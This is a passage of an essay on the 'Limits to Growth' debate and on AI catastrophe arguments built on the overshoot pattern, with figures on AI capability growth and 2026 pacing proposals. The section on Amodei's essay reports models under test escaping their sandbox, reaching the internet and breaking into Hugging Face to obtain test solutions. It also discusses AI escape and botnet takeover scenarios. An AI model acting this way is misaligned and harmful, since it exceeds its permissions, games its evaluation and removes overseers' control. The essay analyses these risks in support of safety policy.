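- It needs land, which also has no substitute.
- Population grows whenever incomes rise.
- Every unit of output adds the same amount of a pollutant that builds up and becomes catastrophic above some level.

In the last case, output can rise only until emissions equal what nature removes at the catastrophic level. In Nordhaus's example of carbon dioxide, if doubling its concentration were catastrophic and emissions per unit of output could not fall, the world economy could have grown by only about a quarter from its 1992 size. He says nobody had shown these premises to be realistic. But if they were true, only technology that cut emissions per unit of output would help, not general improvements in productivity.

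Nordhaus had also complained to Oltmans that World2 had no prices, so its people ran out of resources without trying to conserve or replace them. In 1992 he conceded that prices can signal an absolute scarcity but cannot prevent one. He concluded that theory alone could not settle the argument about limits.

The World3 team answered the technology argument in its 1992 book, as Slaughter (2010) recounts in *Evaluating ‘overshoot and collapse’ futures*. The team argued that adjustments cost money and information arrives late, so a fast-growing society can reach several limits before its remedies work. If people want growth and think only about the near future, the team wrote, "technology and markets can hasten a collapse instead of preventing it".

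The World3 modelers also simulated a world in which innovation is faster than it has ever been. In this scenario, which Herrington describes in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), there is no outright collapse, but welfare still declines somewhat because technology becomes so expensive that too little is left for farming, health and education. So the modelers and their critics both accept that good enough technology can prevent a collapse, but they disagree about how quickly that technology will come and what it will cost.

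World3's reference run declines because extracting resources takes more and more capital, so the productivity of mining is relevant evidence. In American figures that Nordhaus collected, output per hour worked between 1973 and 1989 rose by 3.4 percent a year in coal mining, 4.3 percent in iron mining and 6 percent in copper mining, but fell by 3.5 percent a year in oil and gas. These figures cover one country and measure labour, not capital. But they suggest that it's a mistake to treat all resources as one, as World3 does.

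### How sensitive is the collapse?

The 1972 team said that the simulated world grew and then collapsed under all the assumptions they had tested. In 1992 the authors reported that this was by far the most common result in thousands of runs. Nordhaus thought this proved little. Doubling the simulated world's resources or harvests does not remove any of his lethal conditions, so he was not surprised that it still collapsed.

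He is right that changing a quantity is a weaker test than changing a rate of improvement, but his objection doesn't apply to the later runs with continuous technological progress, one of which ends in abundance.

*Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model* (Vermeulen and De Jongh, 1976) examined how much World3's outcome depends on individual constants, and a later paper proposed a way of dealing with parameter sensitivity in system dynamics generally. When the inputs vary at random to reflect errors in the data, the simulated population varies widely, with a normalised standard deviation of 0.43, but the trends remain predictable. This supports the team's claim that World3 is better for describing behaviour than for giving numbers. Varying the inputs doesn't test the feedback loops, because it leaves them unchanged.

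One of World3's modellers, quoted by EncycloReader, had "relatively great confidence" in the feedback loops, with some exceptions, but called some of the numbers "pure guesses". The modeller worried most about the structural assumptions that factories stay equally productive however many there are, that labour contributes little to output, and that investment is whatever remains after other needs have been met. The third assumption matters a lot in the reference run, where a shortage of investment starts the decline.

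World3 is so large that it is hard to tell which assumption is responsible for a result. Nordhaus told Oltmans that people who build such models "don't have a prayer of understanding" them. Resilience's *Cassandra and the limits to growth*, which defends the model, also describes its diagram as a "spaghetti model" whose logic is very difficult to grasp. Nordhaus added in 1992 that overshoot is unsurprising in a model with so many equations, because large systems of this kind tend to have oscillating solutions.

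### Comparisons with data

The critics in Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) thought the pollution equations were perhaps the weakest part of the study, because they rested largely on opinion. Dennis Meadows replied that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. But the modellers already knew those trends when they chose the numbers, so comparing the model with what happened after 1970 is a better test.

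In 2008, Turner compared the approximate size and direction of the main observed variables from 1970 to 2000 with World3's scenarios and found a close match with the standard run. His 2014 update found that the world was still following that run.

Herrington made the next comparison for a master's thesis at Harvard, under the name Branderhorst. In that thesis, Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, used the 2004 version of World3 and the data available in 2019. She collected figures for ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, and compared them with four scenarios:

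| Scenario | What it assumes | How it ends | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages | Collapse from scarce resources | Third |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | Joint closest |
| Comprehensive technology | Unprecedented innovation | Moderate decline | Joint closest |
| Stabilized world | Better technology and a deliberate end to industrial growth | Welfare stays high | Fourth |

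She measured the gap between each scenario and the data, the gap between their rates of change, and the normalized root mean square difference, which combines the errors over the whole period and scales them so that variables in different units can be compared.

All four scenarios fitted the data closely. Herrington could not choose between the two best because they diverge significantly only after 2020, and she warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking. In the Club of Rome article she nonetheless calls the close fit a testament to World3's accuracy and says she knows of no other model that has forecast so accurately several decades ahead. That seems too generous, because the scenarios end very differently and could barely be distinguished using the data.

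Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, repeatedly adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The largest relative changes were to how long factories last, how long pollution takes to have its effects, and how long it takes to develop land for towns and industry. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

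According to Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025), the recalibrated model predicts a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion rather than pollution. Herrington's two best fits were the scenarios of pollution collapse and expensive technology. Two versions of the same model, both matched to recent data, therefore predict different causes for the end of growth.

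The dates are also unreliable. In the 1992 book's baseline scenario, as Nordhaus reports it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades. Nothing like that happened, and the 2025 Resilience article puts the peak in global food production at about now. The 1992 scenario also had industrial output per person peaking around 2010. The world is already inside the 2023 recalibration's forecast window, so that forecast will soon be tested.

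### Why a match during growth is weak evidence

Systems that later behave differently can grow in almost the same way for a long time. In Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation, the bracketed term that slows growth stays between 0.9 and 1 as long as a growing population is below a tenth of its limit, whatever the delay. During that period, a population that will level off smoothly grows almost as fast as one that will overshoot badly, so telling them apart would take very good data.

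Nordhaus gives another example, a small model in which output depends on the number of workers and births depend on income. He runs it with three sets of constants, and each run begins with exponential growth. Output keeps growing in the first run, swings regularly in the second, and fluctuates with no pattern in the third.

The decades of agreement between World3 and the data are good evidence that it describes growth well, but we can learn little from that agreement about whether growth will end in a collapse. A fit is evidence for one scenario over another only if the other would have fitted worse. It would also help to know how much better World3 does than extending the trends of 1970, which might have matched much of the next few decades too.

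A model could get the peak right and still be wrong about what follows. Nebel and colleagues caution that the links between World3's variables describe a growing world and may change once decline begins. Variables that differ between scenarios before the peak, such as the share of investment that goes into extracting resources, would provide better evidence.

Anyone testing for collapse also has to define it. Slaughter reports that Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, suggested that a collapse is global if at least a billion people lose at least half of something they hold dear within 20 years.

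### A warning that hopes to be wrong

*The Limits to Growth* was written in the hope of being a "self-defeating prophecy". A forecast of famine, for example, may persuade a government to store grain. If nobody starves as a result, the warning was useful, but it may look like a false alarm.

This makes warnings hard to test. If the disaster happens, the people who predicted it were right, and if it doesn't, they can say that people listened, whether or not the warning was sound.

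One way to test whether a warning prevented a collapse is to check whether people did what it asked. The World3 team wanted societies to limit family size and industrial growth, as in the stabilized-world scenario, but Branderhorst found that the world had followed that scenario least. Slaughter thinks society effectively ignored the study after the initial publicity. If that is right, the World3 team can't explain the absence of a collapse by saying that people took their advice.

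But people did change some habits. Birth rates fell and industry used less material per unit of output, so the team adjusted those parts of World3 in 1992. A defender could say that people were responding to the danger, while a critic could say that this was ordinary adaptation the model had underestimated. Comparing World3's curves with the data can't settle the question, because it doesn't show why people changed.

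A warning is easier to judge when researchers can test the cause separately from the disaster. Chemists could test whether chlorine destroys ozone without waiting for the ozone layer to fail, so the success of the treaty on CFCs does not make the warning look mistaken. World3's collapse depends on many relationships, several of which are hard to test this way.

### Which criticisms apply elsewhere

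*The World Model Controversy* (2005) concludes that the dispute was about facts, theories, principles and values. Separating criticisms of World3's numbers from criticisms of the overshoot pattern is more useful for applying the pattern to another field.

Critics have objected to World3's birth-rate curves, pollution equations and dates, to its lack of error analysis, and to the way it lumps all resources together. These objections are about World3's numbers, so they would not weaken an overshoot argument about something else, which would not use those numbers. For the same reason, Turner's and Herrington's comparisons do not support such an argument, because they tested World3's account of population, food and industry.

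Other criticisms would apply to any overshoot argument. The Sussex group objected that the limit, or the means of staying within it, may grow as fast as the load. For AI, the equivalent question is whether control capacity can grow as fast as capability. Nordhaus argued that prices may prompt people to respond to scarcity early enough to avoid an overshoot. Resources' *Limits to the growth debate* accepts that no trend can go on forever, but argues that there are no global physical limits to economic growth within a period that matters for policy. An overshoot argument therefore has to show both that its limit exists and that it is close.

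The same problem of evidence applies to AI catastrophe arguments. Years of rapid growth are consistent with both a smooth levelling-off and a collapse, so we can't tell from growth alone which one is coming.

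## AI catastrophe arguments that follow the overshoot pattern

Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe reason as *The Limits to Growth* does, mostly without mentioning the book. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI capability is growing fast, and faster than control capacity, which is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical tools to understand, test, monitor, restrain and stop AI systems.
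2. Above some level of capability, the existing control capacity fails.
3. Warnings come late, and so does any effective response.
4. Nobody can undo the failure.

If all four premises are true and nobody changes course, AI developers will go past the level of AI they can control and won't get a second try. Each premise matches a part of overshoot and collapse, as a comparison with overgrazed land shows.

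| Premise about AI | Part of the pattern | On overgrazed land |
|---|---|---|
| Capability outgrows control | Growth of the load relative to the limit | The herd grows faster than the grass |
| Control fails above some level | Limit | The number of animals the grass can keep feeding |
| Warnings and responses are late | Delay | The soil thins for years before anyone notices |
| Nobody can undo the failure | Erosion, which turns overshoot into collapse | The soil blows away |

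Without the last premise, we would expect accidents followed by recoveries, as when New England repeatedly built too many sawmills. The accidents could still be very bad, but they would not be a collapse.

The last premise fits the overshoot pattern least well. Overgrazing degrades land gradually, but many AI arguments assume that a system that escaped human control could stop people from regaining it, so a single failure would be enough to cause catastrophe.

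The four premises are also not enough to conclude that an AI system nobody can control would do harm. Too many animals always damage the grass, but such a system does harm only if it has harmful goals or someone uses it harmfully. Anyone who makes the overshoot argument needs a separate reason to expect one or the other.

### Who argues this way

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a very short version of the argument, in which progress on safety takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, they will fail and humanity will be destroyed. In this version, the time available is the gap between one generation of AI and the next.

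The essay also addresses the AI version of the Sussex group's objection, that control might grow as fast as capability. AI systems can help with alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend, and the essay describes this as a big help because human researchers are scarce and slow. But it still matters how much time the AI systems have to do the research.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has emphasised the delay in the political response to AI. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Quartz, he wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In only four years, Amodei writes, AI models have gone from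 barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured how common such arguments are in *Why They Disagree*. They first posted the study in 2025 and later extended it to cover 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks of AI and the chain of premises behind each conclusion. A third, GPT-4.1, checked their answers against the source and combined them. Two people then reviewed 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196.

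The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then had the models group the chains on each side by the mechanism they relied on. Five of the pessimistic groups are close to the overshoot argument:

| Mechanism | Chains | Closest part of the pattern |
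|---|---|---|
| Technology, including AI, outpaces human control | 11 | Growth |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | Growth and limit |
| AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | 9 | Growth and delay |
| Complacency and denial hold up safety work | 6 | Delay |
| AI failures allow no second chance | 3 | Collapse |

Across all the groups, technology or AI progress outpaces control or safety in 20 of the 115 pessimistic chains, or about a sixth. The five groups together make up about a third of the chains. The group about technology in general is the most like *The Limits to Growth*. It covers biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and ends with a civilization that may collapse because it cannot manage "exponential risks".

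The largest pessimistic group, with 14 chains, follows a different pattern. In this argument, a very capable AI pursues goals that most likely have no place for humans, and so displaces or kills them. The argument doesn't depend on speed, because if nobody can ever work out how to give an AI safe goals, developing it slowly would only postpone the disaster. Other guests worried that a few companies or states would use AI to gain permanent power, which doesn't require anyone to lose control of it. So overshoot is a common pattern in AI catastrophe arguments, but many don't follow it.

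These counts cover the guests of one podcast, who are not a representative sample of experts. The models also had to infer at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole study, so some chains are tidier than the speakers' own arguments.

Koçak and colleagues also compared pairs of speakers, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, while Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. LeCun also expects people to find countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies,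 while Yampolskiy replies that this would not help if the first failure is final. In terms of the overshoot argument, they disagree about the delay and about whether the failure would be permanent.

The pattern was similar across all the pairs of optimists and pessimists on existential risk. Koçak and colleagues looked for the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. About 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent were about present facts and 11 percent were about values. Evidence can change people's forecasts and their claims about causes, so the overshoot argument is at least open to testing. The most common optimistic argument, with 10 chains, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which contradicts the premise about growth.

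### Comparisons with *The Limits to Growth*

Few people have explicitly compared AI risk with *The Limits to Growth*. Researchers asking how well anyone can plan ahead for AI have studied the book as a precedent, because it also addressed a threat that was new on such a scale and could arrive with little notice. People tend to expect growth to be linear, so an exponential trend can catch them unprepared. This research compares two kinds of warning, and doesn't establish that AI has a limit like those in the book's World3 model or that exceeding such a limit would erode it.

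In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick argues that critics of "AI doomers" overlook a serious, decades-old tradition of warnings about technology. His two examples are *The Limits to Growth* and a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose theory of collapse differs from World3's. Tainter thinks that societies become more complex to solve their problems, but that each addition takes more resources and achieves less. Eventually a society uses so many resources to maintain itself that it can't cope with a shock, such as a war or a pandemic, that it would once have survived.

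Tainter argues that a nation could slow its own growth to avoid a later collapse, but that this would leave it open to domination by another nation now, so he considers slowing down politically irrational. This point fits AI better than anything in World3, which doesn't model separate countries. AI companies and governments often make the same argument about slowing AI. Butterick doesn't apply either book's mechanism to AI step by step. He asks whether AI presents new risks or is a case of a risk that people had already foreseen.

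Some researchers apply the idea literally, to the physical resources that AI uses. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, describe six barriers to building ever larger AI systems: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, doubtful profits, a shortage of electricity, accountability for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. They warn of "overshoot and collapse" if the industry keeps finding temporary ways around these barriers. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, added data centres to the 2004 version of World3 as a source of pollution, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. They had set the new variables to increase pollution, so the result shows that World3 can include data centres, but not how much harm data centres will do. In both studies the load is AI's use of energy,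 water and materials, and the limit is what the planet or the industry can supply. This is almost the reverse of the catastrophe argument, because physical limits that slowed AI down would give people more time to make it safe, a point some of the podcast's optimists relied on.

### Calls to slow down

People who accept the overshoot argument can try to shorten the delay or slow the growth. Under the 2^(T/d) rule, either halving the delay or doubling the doubling time would cut the peak from eight times the limit to a little under three times. Proposals about AI in 2026 have included both approaches.

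In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Its rival OpenAI had argued in a report the day before that democratic governments, not private companies, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The next month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that, once AI automates AI research, capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

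In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the letter is a request to prepare, and that people could sign it without thinking the time to slow down had come. In terms of the formula, the signatories wanted to shorten the delay. Some readers missed this distinction. The Australian Computer Society's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, for example, describes the letter as begging the government to slow AI down.

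The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, who warned that society might not be ready for how fast AI is progressing. They disagreed on what to do. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like AI companies to design the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

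In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other is an incident at OpenAI in July.

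OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could find and exploit software flaws. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, because they had concluded that it might hold the test solutions.

The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of AI agents, as badly aligned as these, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a severe overshoot but not a collapse, since people could presumably rebuild. Amodei's case for slowing down therefore doesn't depend on the failure being irreversible.

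He proposes three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

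The evaluators would mainly shorten the delay, because outsiders would learn of problems sooner. Limits on the rate of progress would slow the growth. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that there is more to learn, he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Fisheries and polluted rivers are different, because it is almost always better to start earlier. If people can learn to control AI only by studying capable AI, they can't do all the work long before the limit. But they can negotiate agreements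 and set up inspections in advance, which is what the July letter asked for.

### Objections to slowing down

Some critics accept that companies are racing but don't trust them to slow themselves down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

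Others don't want a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, favours continued progress. He doubts that governments will do much to delay it, because AI could transform so much, politics is so polarised and the US is competing so strongly with China. He doesn't expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their own either, though he has wondered whether the letter, the break-in and public opposition to data centres might cause a slowdown.

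Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model during a company's own tests.

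The most common practical objection to a slowdown is that China would keep going and overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

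ChinaTalk estimates that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Such limits have never been tried, and a determined Chinese government might respond by investing more. Even so, the estimate weakens the claim that slowing down must mean losing, and that claim is a major reason to expect a late response.

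By then, proposals to slow AI were slowly beginning to reach legislation. When a draft federal AI bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn, the company said that some ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, were so new that it was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi took the bill's weakness as a very bad sign.

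*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). This would guarantee some time, though perhaps not enough, for safety work between model generations, which is when the danger arises according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

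A limit on speed also requires a way to measure progress. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model's skill at predicting text is easier to measure than its ability to escape human control, but the two could rise at different rates.

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that the example is still "woefully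 inadequate".

Casar and Amodei disagree mainly about the limit. If people can learn to control AI of any capability given enough time, then slowing down is enough. If there is a level of AI that nobody could ever control, slowing down only postpones the overshoot, and the safe course is to stop below that level.

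## How fast AI capability grows against how fast anyone responds

Wherever the limit for AI lies, the size of an overshoot depends on how many times capability doubles before people respond, so we need to know both the growth rate and the response time. Researchers have spent years measuring growth, but hardly anyone has measured response times. Some cases from 2026 have known dates that we can use to estimate them.

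### Two measures of growth

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

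From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. The new estimates show the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are slower than the 89-day figure. The UK's AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the horizon at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

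By then METR was running out of tasks. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks in November. For the six months in between, nobody could use the most-watched measure of AI progress to see how far the newest models had got. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have nearly tripled over those months.

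The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using estimates of how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

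Time horizons double every few months while ECI scores rise by a steady number of points, and the two trends are consistent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam repeats a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about once every 4.3 months, which is close to the rate the AI Security Institute found.

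Both measures rely mainly on models that the public can use, and growth inside the companies may be faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. It is very uncertain whether the five-point rule holds for the unreleased models, but if it does, a rate 1.9 times as high would cut a four-month doubling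 time to about two months.

### How much to trust the numbers

METR's estimates for the strongest models are very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, so the uncertainty about one model covers more than a year of progress. Lee argues that an apparent speed-up at the end of the chart may be noise. Modelling choices matter much less. In March, METR (2026) calculated that capping the length of tasks at eight hours would lower the 50 percent horizon by 10 to 15 percent.

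Some of the fast growth in AI time horizons that METR measured between 2023 and early 2025 may come from a statistical problem. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, longer tasks are harder in roughly the way METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easy stretch in those two years, from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of an hour in early 2025.

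Others object to the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that a computer has to be able to score them, that they involve no other people, that mistakes rarely have consequences, and that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample. METR admits much of this. It compares its agents to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a test. In one exercise in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

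Naam has better evidence than most critics because it comes from real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at tasks their own researchers set. The length of task the models can complete with 80 percent reliability is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for impossible tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

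A fixed 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would lag the benchmark by only 20 months. Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. That would matter more if it holds, because slower growth would mean a smaller overshoot, but five months at one company is too short a record to show whether it will.

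AI also looks less capable on other measures that include judgment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, spending up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated the largest budget at which each model would be a better buy than a human researcher, and the results ranged from $0 to $3,300. In the November update, METR's staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

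### Exponential on which scale?

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it may be unclear whether progress in a field is exponential or linear, and that people seldom discuss which scale is more natural. The paper uses the example of chess programs, which gain roughly the same number of Elo points each year, so their progress looks linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured in odds, the same programs are improving exponentially.

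Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He thinks nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

The 2^(T/d) rule is awkward to apply to AI capability because it came from loads like fish catches and tons of pollutant, where doubling has a definite meaning. A time horizon can also double in minutes, but that may not be twice the capability, and on the ECI the same progress is just five more points. The size of the overshoot therefore depends on the scale used.

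Changing the scale does not change the date when a model crosses the limit, though, because a model past the limit on one scale is past it on every scale that ranks models in the same order. Lewis's objection therefore does not undermine the claim that capability will cross a limit before people respond, but any claim about how many times over the limit it will be depends on the units.

A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. METR's tasks are self-contained exercises, and a model could get much better at them without gaining any skill useful for an attack. Harm depends on a model's skills, its goals, what it can reach and how good the defences are. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a hole in the test environment mattered as much as the agents' skill. Ord compares the horizon to the average time between breakdowns of a machine. A model with an infinite horizon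 would do tasks of that kind with perfect reliability, but it would not necessarily be good at everything else.

### How long one turn of the research loop takes

AI companies now use AI to help build their next models, so growth may speed itself up. Economists often model this by letting the rate of improvement depend on capability *A* raised to some power *r*. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord thinks that result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. A real model has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can improve its successor, so capability rises in steps:

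A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Each step takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If no step can take less than, say, a week, only finitely many fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the steps are. It can go to infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, halving each time, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

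Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. He considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle into a faster exponential once generation times could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

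Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each stage of the loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow the whole loop.

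A doubling time doesn't show the generation time, which matters to anyone trying to respond. A loop that improves capability by 19 percent every month has a four-month doubling time, and so does a loop that improves it eightfold every year. A regulator who needs three months to react would fall about three models behind in the first case. In the second, the regulator would have plenty of time, but the next model would be eight times as capable, with nothing in between to learn from. Ord worries that larger jumps between models take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about three months of one another, which gives some indication of its generation time, though nobody outside the company can tell how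 much each model contributed to the next.

### From break-in to pause

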